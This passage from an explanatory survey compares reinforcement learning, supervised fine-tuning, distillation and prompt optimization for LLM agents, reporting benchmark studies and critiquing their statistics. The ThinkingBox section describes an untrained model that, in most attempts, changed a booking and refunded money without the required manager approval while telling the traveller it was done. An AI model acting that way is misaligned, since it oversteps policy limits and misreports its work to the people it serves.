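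Each model made 64 attempts per problem. These are the results with up to five searches:

| Problems | Measure | Instructions only | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Success on one attempt | 42.5% | 42.7% | 43.3% |
| Maths | Solved within 64 attempts | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Comparison | Success on one attempt | 18.6% | 39.8% | 27.8% |
| Comparison | Solved within 64 attempts | 82 | 85 | 86 |
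| Bridge | Success on one attempt | 36.3% | 27.4% | 33.5% |
| Bridge | Solved within 64 attempts | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On bridge questions, the untrained model did slightly better than the RL model with a single attempt. The RL model caught up at about four attempts, and at 64 attempts it solved four more questions than the untrained model. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite in maths, where RL models led with one attempt and lost their lead with many. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL enlarged the set of problems the agent can solve but made the agent slightly less reliable, and that this happened only where one search depends on another.

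### Whether the agent gained an ability

The lead of four comes from five bridge questions that only the RL model solved and one that only the untrained model solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least this unevenly about 22% of the time, so chance could easily explain the result. Such counts can also move without relevant training. The SFT model solved five more maths problems than the untrained one, although its training contained no maths.

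Bad luck can also make a question look unsolvable, since an agent with a 1% success rate on it will fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time. If both models had this success rate on a dozen questions, chance alone would, on average, make it look as if RL had added the ability to solve three of them and destroyed the ability to solve another three.

Other training runs in the same study gave smaller gains. An RL checkpoint saved 150 steps earlier solved 78 bridge questions, one more than the untrained model. A variant with a bonus for finding new combinations of paragraphs also solved 78, although a memory conflict on the researchers' computers cut that run short.

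The difference between RL and SFT is harder to attribute to chance. Of the ten bridge questions that only one of the two models solved, the RL model solved nine. A split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time if each model were equally likely to be the one that succeeded. But much of the difference arose because SFT made the model worse. It lost seven questions that the untrained model could solve and gained three. The SFT demonstrations used the exact titles of the right paragraphs as search queries, which an agent can't know in advance, so demonstrations from another source might have done less harm.

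The scores at lower search limits also cast doubt on the explanation. If RL had taught the agent to connect one search to the next, its advantage should appear when it is allowed a second search. But with one search, the untrained model solved 67 bridge questions within 64 attempts and the RL model solved 71. Raising the limit to five searches added ten questions for each, so the RL model's lead stayed at four. The high scores with one search also suggest that many bridge questions don't require two, perhaps because one paragraph contains enough for the model to guess or remember the rest.

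On comparison questions, a harness that stopped the untrained model after two searches would have improved its success on a single attempt as much as RL did. RL seems to have raised the agent's success rate from 18.6% to 27.8%, but with a limit of two searches, the untrained model scored 31.6% and the RL model 29.9%. The untrained model did worse when it could search more, presumably because it kept searching when it should have answered.

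### What changed in the agent's searches

To find the source of the RL model's advantage on bridge questions, Zhai and colleagues also counted the different sequences of search queries that each model produced in 64 attempts at the same question. The untrained model averaged 40.1, the RL model 45.5 and the SFT model 14.7. An agent that keeps trying the same few queries has fewer chances to find one that works, which helps explain why the SFT model solved fewer questions within 64 attempts. This lack of variety can't be the whole explanation, because SFT also lowered success on a single attempt.

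They then measured how well the untrained model predicted the text of the RL model's successful attempts. It predicted the reasoning less well than the queries, with a perplexity of 3.08 against 2.07, and they infer that RL mainly changed how the agent uses what it finds. But queries tend to be predictable anyway, because they often repeat names from the question. Without the same figures for the untrained model's own attempts, the gap is weak evidence of what RL changed.

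A more direct test swapped the models' roles. Zhai and colleagues took the queries and retrieved paragraphs from one model's first successful attempt at each question, removed its reasoning, and asked either model to answer from them:

| Searches by | Answer by | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Untrained model | 10 of 77 |
| Untrained model | RL model | 11 of 77 |
| RL model | Untrained model | 12 of 81 |
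| RL model | RL model | 12 of 81 |

Changing the answering model changed the score by at most one question, whichever model had done the searching. The scores are also strangely low, given that every set of paragraphs came from an attempt that had ended in the right answer. The researchers attribute this to the different prompt format, which left no room for step-by-step reasoning. With so few successes, we can't tell from this test whether RL improved the searching or the answering.

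In its attempts at all five questions that only the RL model solved, the untrained model usually found the right first paragraph but then rephrased the first question, wrote a query that was too specific, or picked out the wrong name. The RL model tended to copy the right name into its next query. This is a plausible explanation of a real improvement, but it rests on five questions chosen because the RL model had solved them.

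The researchers describe the mechanism as reweighting, in which RL made some of the model's existing strategies more likely without adding much to the set. This is hard to reconcile with their formal definition of a new ability, which requires a problem that the original model couldn't solve with unlimited attempts. With ordinary sampling, a language model gives every possible response at least a tiny probability, so almost nothing could meet that definition. The experiment can show that, after RL, the model could solve some questions within 64 attempts that it couldn't before. That would be useful in practice, but it is compatible with sharpening.

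### Succeeding on every attempt

Microsoft found a much larger effect of RL on reliability on office tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced ThinkingBox, a simulated workplace where agents handle requests for a shop, a hotel company, a car insurer and the support desks of a bank and a consultancy. Another language model plays the person making the request and gives some details only if the agent asks. The agent uses tools to look up and change records, typically taking about six actions per task. A program compares the final records with the correct ones and fails the attempt if any change is missing, wrong or extra. In 477 of the 507 tasks, only the records are graded, so an agent can pass even if it misdescribes what it did.

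The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B with 50 steps of GRPO on 187 tasks outside the benchmark, using the verdict on the final records as the reward. They chose tasks the model could already do some of the time, with estimated success rates between 8% and 90%. This gave GRPO the mix of successes and failures it needs, but also made the experiment more likely to improve reliability than to produce new abilities.

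They tested the model on each benchmark task 20 times before and after training. Li and colleagues report the average success rates. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), Microsoft's account of the experiment, gives the number of tasks the model passed every time. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of another Microsoft post, gives the number it passed at least once.

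| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks passed on all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

In one task, a traveller asks to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, but company policy requires a manager's approval first. According to Kundu and Milletari, the untrained model changed the room without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded money, and told the traveller it was done. After RL, it never changed the booking or payments. PyTorchKR adds that all the records were correct in 19 of the 20 attempts, up from 5. The model could already handle the request correctly before RL, but RL made it do so much more reliably.

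The near-tripling of perfect scores exaggerates the improvement, because the chance of passing 20 attempts in a row compounds in the same way as the chance of getting 20 steps right. A task with a 95% success rate has a 36% chance of a perfect score, and at 99% the chance is 82%. Small improvements on tasks the model had nearly mastered can therefore add many perfect scores. Compounding could also help explain the rise in the average. On a six-action task, improving the reliability of each action from about 90% to 92% would be enough to raise the success rate from 52% to 61%. But compounding doesn't explain the failures on the hotel task, which came from one bad decision rather than accumulated slips.

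According to PyTorchKR, Microsoft interprets the results as sharpening. The model became more consistent, but the number of tasks it could do at all fell slightly, by seven, perhaps because it lost some unlikely routes to success. This drop is weak evidence of lost ability, since a model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing all 20 attempts. The rise in reliability is far too large to attribute to chance.

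Even after RL, the model was much less consistent than some larger ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a slightly lower average success rate, at 58.3%, but passed 231 tasks on all 20 attempts. Two agents with nearly the same average can therefore differ greatly in how reliably they complete a particular task.

Li and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, adjusting only a small set of added weights. Its average score rose from 5.7% to 13.3%, mostly because of shop tasks, where it rose from 19.9% to 41.9%. On bank support, it rose only from 1.2% to 2.4%. As with the movie quote and the composition tasks, RL helped most where the model already succeeded some of the time.

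It is unclear how far these gains would carry over to other work. PyTorchKR notes that Microsoft's post calls the benchmark out-of-distribution, meaning different in kind from the training tasks, while the training code's documentation says that the tasks come from the same workflow domains and makes no such claim. The 187 training tasks aren't public, so outsiders can't check whether the benchmark differs in kind from them. The agent also used the same harness in training and testing, so the results don't show how well it would work with unfamiliar tools.

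ThinkingBox and the search experiment give nearly opposite results. In ThinkingBox, RL raised the average and left the number of solvable tasks about the same. On the search experiment's bridge questions, the average fell slightly and the number solved perhaps rose. This may be because the search agent's training was less effective. Each update used only two questions, and the success rate during training swung between 0% and 94%, with no clear upward trend in the second half of the run. ThinkingBox used 18 tasks per update and replaced any task on which all eight attempts had the same result.

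### Searching or answering from memory

An agent also has to decide whether to use a tool at all. A language model may be able to name the director of a famous film without searching, in which case a search takes time and may turn up a misleading paragraph. A reward for the final answer alone doesn't penalize unnecessary searches.

Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time when it searches and 70% of the time when it answers from memory, and does each half the time. In GRPO, the attempts with a search get an average advantage of about +0.12 and the others about −0.12. Training therefore pushes the agent towards searching every time, although most searches make no difference to the answer.

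In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) found this kind of drift in Qwen3-4B. They took questions that the agent had answered correctly early in GRPO training using zero, one or two searches, and followed them to step 240. The number of searches rose substantially in all three groups. Some answers stayed correct with the extra searches, while others became wrong after the agent retrieved misleading text.

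After ordinary RL, the agent searched less than the original model and answered more questions correctly. On questions that need several facts, the model with instructions only made 3.43 searches on average and got 30.0% right, while the trained agent made 3.16 and got 45.4% right. On questions that usually need one fact, searches fell from 2.27 to 1.41 and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 55.0%. RL made searching more productive overall, even though the agent also learned to make unnecessary searches.

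The obvious remedy is to penalize searches in the reward. Chen and colleagues tested an existing method of this kind, which gave these results for Qwen3-4B alongside ordinary RL and their own method:

| Method | Several facts: accuracy | Several facts: searches | One fact: accuracy | One fact: searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 45.4% | 3.16 | 55.0% | 1.41 |
| RL with a penalty for searching | 41.3% | 2.06 | 54.9% | 1.02 |
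| Chen and colleagues | 46.8% | 2.60 | 55.9% | 1.16 |

The penalty did almost no harm on the simpler questions, where the extra searches were mostly unnecessary. On the harder ones, it lowered accuracy by about four points because the agent also skipped searches it needed.

Chen and colleagues instead had the model attempt each training question both with and without the search tool. If it succeeded only with the tool, they added a small amount of SFT on the correct attempt that used the fewest searches. If it could succeed without the tool, they added SFT on one of its correct answers from memory. If it failed both ways, they used only ordinary RL. The training on each question therefore depended on what the model knew, and it changed as the model learned.

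Across all seven question sets, this raised accuracy by an average of 1.85 points over ordinary RL and cut searches by 18%. More than a third of the accuracy gain came from Bamboogle, a set so small that its 4.8-point improvement amounts to six questions. The drop in searches is better supported, and Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar drop on the harder questions.

When the researchers took the lessons from a model that had already finished RL, the new agent searched even less but lost about a point of accuracy on the harder questions. It was learning to skip searches that it still needed, because the finished model could do without them.

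One weakness of the method is that it treats a question as known after a single correct answer from memory. If the model guesses right 10% of the time, it has a 57% chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts, and the extra training then rewards the guess. The researchers kept the weight of this training low, and accuracy fell sharply when they raised it. Leaving out the examples in which a search was necessary also reduced accuracy on the harder questions to 43.6%, below that of ordinary RL. An agent needs examples of both searching and answering from memory to learn when a search is worthwhile.

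## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared on new tasks

Most of the experiments so far tested models on the kind of task they had trained on. Agents will also meet tasks whose rules have changed, and many researchers expect RL to prepare them for this better than SFT does. They often cite *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). Later experiments suggest that much of the difference between the two methods came from the demonstrations used for SFT.

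### Changing the rules after training

Chu and colleagues used a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model has to combine the values of four cards to make 24, using each card once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, so an ace, a 3, a king and a 6 could give 3 × 10 − 6 × 1. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The old formula then gives 33, so the model has to find another, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3. The prompt stated the current rule each time.

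In the navigation task, the model followed written directions through city streets, one move at a time. It trained with compass commands such as "east" and then had to use relative ones such as "left". Both tasks had a text version and a version with images.

The researchers first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some SFT on the original rules. They then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computing power for each. These are the scores under the changed rules:

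| Task | After the first SFT | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation scores are for single moves. Whole routes are much harder, and in the version with images neither method completed more than 1% of them under the new commands. The fall to 1.3% may exaggerate how much the model lost, because an attempt ends if the model uses up its two tries at a move. The example routes begin with a turn, so a model that keeps writing "east" may never reach the stretches where it only has to go forward.

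RL also did better when the rules stayed the same but the surroundings changed. After training in New York, the models were tested on 18 routes in nine cities around the world. RL raised the number of routes they completed from 3 (16.7%) to 14 (77.8%), while more SFT lowered it to 2 (11.1%).

In the card game, RL gave the model practice at correcting its mistakes, an advantage that has little to do with memorization. A program flagged wrong formulas and let the model try again, up to five times, while the SFT demonstrations contained only a correct first answer. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of tries, RL improved the text score under the new rule by 6.0 points with ten tries but by only 0.5 points with one. Much of what carried over to the new rule may therefore have been skill at correcting mistakes.

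The researchers also tried SFT on records that included mistakes and the program's feedback, but the score under the new rule still fell. They concluded that SFT memorizes regardless of the training data, although all of those records used the same card values.

### Demonstrations that vary the instructions

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, looked for the cause of the failure using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. They trained models with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested them with others, such as the numbers 1 to 4. After ordinary SFT, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of puzzles with the original commands and none with the new ones.

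The researchers then gave the same model a fake test in which the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring program accepted only the original words. The model scored 93%. It could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the sentence defining the commands because that sentence never changed during training.

Their remedy was to vary the sentence. Each new Sokoban demonstration used four random words as commands and defined them in the prompt, and the card game demonstrations used several different values for jacks, queens and kings. They also tried demonstrations with written-out reasoning in place of bare answers. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

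| Training | Sokoban: original | Sokoban: numbers as commands | Sokoban: larger grid, two boxes | Cards: original | Cards: values 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 6% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 78% | 7% |
| SFT, reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 95% | 86% |
| SFT, varied prompts and reasoning | 100% | 98% | 40% | 96% | 89% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% | 93% | 80% |

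Lin and colleagues' claim that varied prompts resolve the failures found by Chu and colleagues holds for renamed commands. On the card rule that Chu and colleagues actually tested, however, varied prompts raised the score by only one point. That rule required the model to calculate with numbers above 10, which never appeared in its training, and the model managed this only after seeing written-out reasoning.

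This is good evidence that SFT can cope with changed rules, but weaker evidence that it can replace RL, because the reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had already trained on the same tasks with RL. The RL runs in the comparison were also uneven. After RL, Llama-3.1-8B, the other model in the study, solved only 43% of puzzles with the original commands, so it had little skill to transfer. But in the card game with five cards instead of four, RL beat the best SFT version of Llama, 37% to 23%.

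### Giving SFT as many examples as RL

Comparisons of the two methods often use the same questions for both, but in RL the model makes several attempts at each question, while in SFT it trains on a single answer. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrected for this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 maths problems, using GRPO with eight attempts per problem, and tested it on five maths benchmarks and twelve others covering areas such as science, planning and Chinese exams. RL raised the average score on the twelve non-maths benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8, although its training contained only maths.

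For SFT they built datasets of four sizes:

- One correct answer for each problem, about 15,000 examples.
- One correct answer for each problem that the model had solved at least once during RL, about 10,000 examples.
- As many correct answers to each problem as RL had produced, about 39,000 examples.
- As many attempts of any kind as RL had made, about 138,000 examples, of which 71% ended in a wrong answer.

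The demonstrations came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the RL-trained model itself. Some datasets mixed the two. The averages on the twelve benchmarks were:

| Source of the demonstrations | About 15,000 examples | About 138,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture | 40.1 | 44.4 |

In maths, SFT matched RL even with the smaller datasets. On the other benchmarks, SFT needed more data, and the extra data helped far more when it came from the RL-trained model. With 39,000 correct answers, SFT came close to RL. Repeating those answers three times took nearly as much computing as training on the largest dataset, but worked less well than adding new attempts.

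Hou and colleagues' results show that SFT can generalize about as well as RL, although they conclude that it can generalize better. Their best SFT mixture led RL by 0.6 points, about the standard error of that difference, and they trained each model only once. Text from the RL-trained model made up 90% of the best mixture for Qwen2.5-7B but 50% for Qwen3-8B-Base, where the lead over RL was 0.1 points. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), which plans to compare GRPO with SFT on a model's own correct answers, sets a stricter test, in which a difference counts only if it is more than twice the spread between repeated runs and favors the same method on a second, harder set of problems.

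### Answer format and the need for an RL-trained source

Some of the benchmark scores are too low to reflect what the models knew. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing would score around 10%. The untrained model scored 9.2%, the RL-trained model scored 45.7%, and the model trained with SFT on 15,000 answers from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. That last score is far below chance, so the scoring program probably found no usable answer in most of the responses.

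Hou and colleagues don't test this explanation, but their appendix gives the separate scores, which allow a rough check. Leaving out MMLU-Pro and its close relative MMLU-Pro+ changes the comparison considerably:

| Model | All twelve benchmarks | Without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, 15,000 answers from Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT, 15,000 answers from the RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.2 |
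| SFT, 15,000 answers, best mixture | 40.1 | 44.5 |

On the remaining ten benchmarks, RL's lead over SFT on the stronger model's answers shrinks from about 9 points to 3, and its lead over the best mixture almost disappears, so SFT nearly catches up without the larger datasets. RL's gains are also concentrated in a few benchmarks. Besides the MMLU-Pro pair, scores on a set of hard puzzles and a planning test each rose by about 30 points, while scores on the other eight benchmarks rose by an average of 1.7. Training on maths may have taught the model to reason before answering and to give its final answer in a form the program could read, which are useful habits but not a broad improvement in reasoning.

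With the largest dataset, too, the gain on the twelve benchmarks depended little on whether the examples ended correctly. Nearly three quarters of the examples ended in a wrong answer, and SFT trained the model to imitate all of them in full. When the researchers replaced about 10,000 of the wrong examples with correct attempts, the average score went from 43.7 to 43.4. They suggest this is because the wrong attempts still contain mostly sound steps, and two language models used to check samples found this to be true in 82% and 91% of cases.

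Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods. Another model sorted the solutions into 138 methods, such as induction or modular arithmetic. One attempt per problem covered 101 methods, and eight attempts covered 132. When they removed the rarer methods from the training data, correct uses of such methods on MMLU-Pro fell from 108 to 40. But MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so losing 68 correct answers would lower accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

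They also prove, for a one-layer network and a single training step, that SFT neglects rare methods while RL learns every correct method equally. The network in the proof starts with no preference among the methods, whereas a real model starts with strong preferences. RL tends to preserve these preferences among the model's successful responses, as it did with the film agent's searches and lucky guesses.

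The source of the data limits the practical conclusion more than any of this. At the largest size, SFT on Qwen3-14B's attempts alone reached 36.7, and every version that came close to RL used text from the RL-trained model, which a developer could get only by running RL first. The experiment shows that SFT can copy most of what RL produced into a fresh model, but not that SFT could have produced it without RL. Training a version on the untrained model's own correct answers would have tested that directly, but the experiment didn't include one.

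### Leaving out the hardest examples

SFT did better outside maths when trained on 10,000 examples, all from problems the model had solved during RL, than on 15,000 examples that included unsolved problems. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had already proposed a reason: GRPO automatically skips examples on which every attempt fails, while SFT trains on them too.

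The experiments used models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that read both images and text. The model attempted each training example eight times. An example counted as hard if all eight attempts failed, easy if all succeeded, and medium otherwise. SFT on the hard examples alone made the 7-billion-parameter model 7 points better at recognizing objects in ordinary photographs, but 14 points worse at recognizing them in drawings and other artistic depictions. SFT on the same number of medium examples improved recognition by the same 7 points on photographs and by 1 point on artistic depictions.

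They then compared full training runs on four tests with unfamiliar images. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.6% after SFT on all examples, 59.5% after GRPO, 60.4% after SFT on medium examples and 61.1% after SFT on all but the hard ones. (The paper prints the last figure as 62.1, but its four scores average 61.1.) Hard examples made up only 13.5% of the data but caused the largest changes to the weights, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that SFT does more damage the further it moves a model from where it started.

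Filtering took a third to a fifth of the time that GRPO needed, but it still required the model to attempt every example and a program to mark the results. Filtering can also remove useful examples. Cai and colleagues deliberately used SFT on maths problems that a model couldn't solve, because those were the ones that could teach it something new. Hard examples may extend what a model can do on the training task while making it less adaptable elsewhere. The evidence that they reduce adaptability comes mainly from labelling and locating objects in pictures, so it may not hold for agents.

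### A teacher instead of a reward

On-policy distillation trains a model on its own attempts, as RL does, but replaces the reward with scores that a stronger model, the teacher, gives to every token. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that offers tools for training models, explains the method in *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025).

The student model writes an attempt. The teacher then reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The advantage of a token is

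A = log π_teacher − log π_student,

where each π is the probability that the model in question gives to the token, given everything before it. Suppose the film agent finds the paragraph that names the director and then repeats its first search. If the student had a 40% chance of starting that query and the teacher would have had a 2% chance, the advantage is ln(0.02 / 0.4), or about −3.0. Had the student started a query for the director, which the teacher would have done 80% of the time, the advantage would have been about +0.7. GRPO would have treated both queries alike if the attempts had ended in the same score.

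In one of the company's examples, the student has to work out how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan, and it treats the problem as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalizes the words that begin this wrong line of thought but barely penalizes the wrong final number, because that number is predictable from what came before.

Thinking Machines Lab quotes a comparison from the developers of Qwen3. They began with an 8-billion-parameter model after SFT on a teacher's answers and trained it further in two ways:

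| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| The same, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

In the company's own experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 60% on AIME 2024 after SFT on 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation on about 77,000 more prompts raised the score to 70%. Extrapolating from the trend in SFT scores, the company estimates that SFT alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%.

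So a model can learn from its own attempts without any reward for correct answers, at a fraction of the cost of RL. The gain over more SFT also suggests that learning from its own attempts matters. But the method still depended on earlier RL, because the company used Qwen3-8B as the teacher, which it describes as having learned to reason through RL. Hou and colleagues and Lin and colleagues also relied on an RL-trained model for their best demonstrations, so in all three cases a cheaper method copied behaviour that RL had produced.

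A higher-scoring teacher doesn't always train a better student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that on-policy distillation works only if the student and teacher reason in compatible ways and the teacher can do something the student hasn't already seen in training. Compatibility may explain why Hou and colleagues got better results with text from an RL-trained copy of the student than with text from the stronger Qwen3-14B.

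RL can work without a suitable teacher if there is a way to check answers. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues (2026) compared several explanations of why RL can beat direct training on the same preference data. They found the most support for the idea that RL helps when checking an answer is easier than producing one. In the card game, for example, it is easy to check that (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 makes 24, but finding the formula takes some searching. A simple checker also narrows the search to behaviour that would pass the check.

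### When RL after SFT pays off

In the Qwen3 comparison, RL raised an SFT-trained model's score on AIME 2024 by 12.6 points. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that this took about as much compute as SFT on 2 million prompts, which might have produced a similar score. RL may therefore offer little over further SFT to a developer with a strong teacher model and plenty of prompts. A developer trying to surpass existing models doesn't have that alternative, because there is no stronger model to learn from.

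RL also depends on the SFT that comes before it. When Chu and colleagues skipped SFT in the card game, every RL run failed because the model's output rambled and the scoring program couldn't find an answer in it. Lin and colleagues fixed a similar problem with only ten steps of SFT. *ACLArena* (2026) reports that when search agents were trained with RL but no SFT, they produced fewer valid responses and ran out of space more often. With SFT first, most of the later gain in ability came from RL. Zhai and colleagues trained a search agent with RL alone, but their starting model had already learned to follow instructions.

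Too much SFT, on the other hand, can leave a model that RL cannot repair. Chu and colleagues applied RL to a navigation model after so much SFT that fewer than 1% of its moves were right under the new commands, and RL never brought the score back. Researchers at the Mila AI institute found a similar limit. In their experiments, RL mainly restored the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks after SFT had damaged it, and failed to do so if the SFT had been too short or too long. In the original navigation result, Chu and colleagues measured RL's improvement from a model that had already had some SFT, so part of the rise from 80.8% to 91.8% could be recovery from that SFT.

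Developers can't decide when to stop SFT by picking the model that scores best after it. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2026) reports many cases in which that score failed to predict the result after RL, and some in which the model with the higher SFT score ended up substantially worse. Simple or repetitive training data can raise the SFT score without making the model a much better starting point for RL. In *TailSFT* (2026), Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues therefore drop examples during SFT once the model has learned them, so that training focuses on less familiar ones.

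This is nearly the opposite of the advice from Lu and colleagues, who drop the examples that the model finds hardest. But Lu and colleagues wanted a finished model that copes with unfamiliar images, while Malladi and colleagues want a model that gives RL a wide range of attempts to work with.

Research on combining the two methods is unsettled. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that in some experiments, SFT helped later RL mainly when the starting model was weak and could do harm when it was strong. Other studies had reported that more elaborate combinations beat SFT followed by RL, but some of those gains came from bugs in the training software, and SFT followed by RL did best once the bugs were fixed.

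SFT may affect whether RL looks like sharpening. Qu describes experiments that applied RL to models partway through their general training. RL after SFT tended to concentrate the model on fewer responses, while RL without SFT could improve both single-attempt scores and scores over many attempts. This is hard to reconcile with the crossing curves that Yue and colleagues found in base models trained with RL without SFT first. Qwen's base models may have been trained on worked maths solutions during their general training, which could explain the conflict because it would have had much the same effect as SFT.

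## When a better prompt matches reinforcement learning

Most of the experiments so far compared RL with SFT, or with a model given a short prompt that nobody had tried to improve. Automatic prompt optimization improves the prompt by trial and error and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, July 2025; ICLR 2026) reported that its prompt optimizer beat GRPO by an average of 6 points across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer attempts.

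### One cycle with the film agent

In GEPA's version of HotpotQA, the agent follows a fixed procedure with a separate prompt for each step. It searches using the original question, summarizes what it finds, writes a second query, searches again and answers. The starting prompt for the second query is only an instruction to produce a query from the question and the summary.

Suppose the film agent works this way. Its first search finds the paragraph about the film, and the summary names José María Forqué. The second query then rephrases the original question, finds the same paragraph again, and the agent gives a wrong answer. One cycle of GEPA goes as follows:

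1. The program runs the agent on three training questions and records everything it wrote and retrieved.
2. A scoring program gives each attempt a score and a comment. For HotpotQA, the comment lists the relevant documents still missing, in this case the page about Forqué.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the records and the comments, diagnoses the failure, and rewrites the prompt for one of the steps.
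4. The agent tries the same three questions with the new prompt. If the score improves, the program tests the prompt on 300 other questions and adds it to a pool.

One prompt that GEPA produced for the second query includes the instructions the film agent needs, which are to avoid paraphrasing the question and to search for something the summary mentions but the first search didn't cover.

The next cycle starts from a prompt in the pool, which isn't always the one with the best average. Suppose prompt A solves questions 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only question 4, and prompt C solves questions 1 and 2. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every question, but keeps B because no other prompt solves question 4. It picks A three times as often as B. On four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the program always rewrote the best prompt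 so far.

### The comparison with GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B:

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against Wikipedia) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| IFBench (obeying constraints on the output) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
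| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 49.0 | 54.8 |

The two search tasks account for more than 90% of GEPA's total lead. Its lead averages 0.7 points across the other four tasks, and GRPO did better on one of them, AIME. On the search tasks, GEPA received comments that named the missing documents, while GRPO received only a score. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of changing the prompt instead of the weights from the effect of more detailed feedback.

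The figure of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts and GRPO used 24,000. But GRPO made the model slightly worse on that task, so the ratio is weak evidence of how fast RL learns. GEPA's complete runs used between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts, or 3 to 13 times fewer than GRPO's. GEPA used most of those attempts to compare prompts on questions set aside for that purpose, rather than to learn from failures.

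### Whether RL had reached its limit

The RL runs had 500 steps, each with 12 attempts at four questions. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, instead of the full model. According to the paper, gradients accumulated for 20 steps before each update. If the 20 and the 500 refer to the same kind of step, the weights changed only 25 times.

On HotpotQA, GRPO gained one point, or three questions out of 300. Chen and colleagues' RL had added about 15 points on similar questions, though their agent could choose how often to search. RL can evidently do more on this kind of task than it did here. The adapter is probably not the main reason for the small gain. Agrawal and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer, and the 13-parameter experiments had shown that RL can achieve a lot by training very few parameters.

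In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) ran RL for much longer, until it stopped improving or reached 1,500 steps. They conclude that prompt optimization alone typically can't match the gains from changing the weights. Their conclusion is somewhat more credible because one of them is the first author of GEPA.

Their own method combines the two. Every six RL updates, GEPA refreshes a set of four or eight prompts, and the attempts in each RL group are divided among them. The combination needed a third as many training steps as RL to reach RL's best score on HoVer and on predicting the output of programs, and about 70% as many in maths. The researchers also fitted curves to estimate where each method would level off:

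| Task | RL alone | RL with GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting program output | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Maths | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| HoVer, hard version | 17.3% | 25.0% |

These ceilings are extrapolations, but the combined method also scored higher within the training runs. At equal reward, its weight updates had moved the model up to 70% less from the original, measured by KL divergence. The prompts apparently provided some of what RL would otherwise have trained into the weights.

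Prompts can also help when every attempt at a problem fails, which leaves GRPO with no learning signal. *P^2O* (2026) uses GEPA to find prompts that produce some successes on such problems, then uses RL to train the improvement into the weights.

### Why some tasks don't respond to prompts

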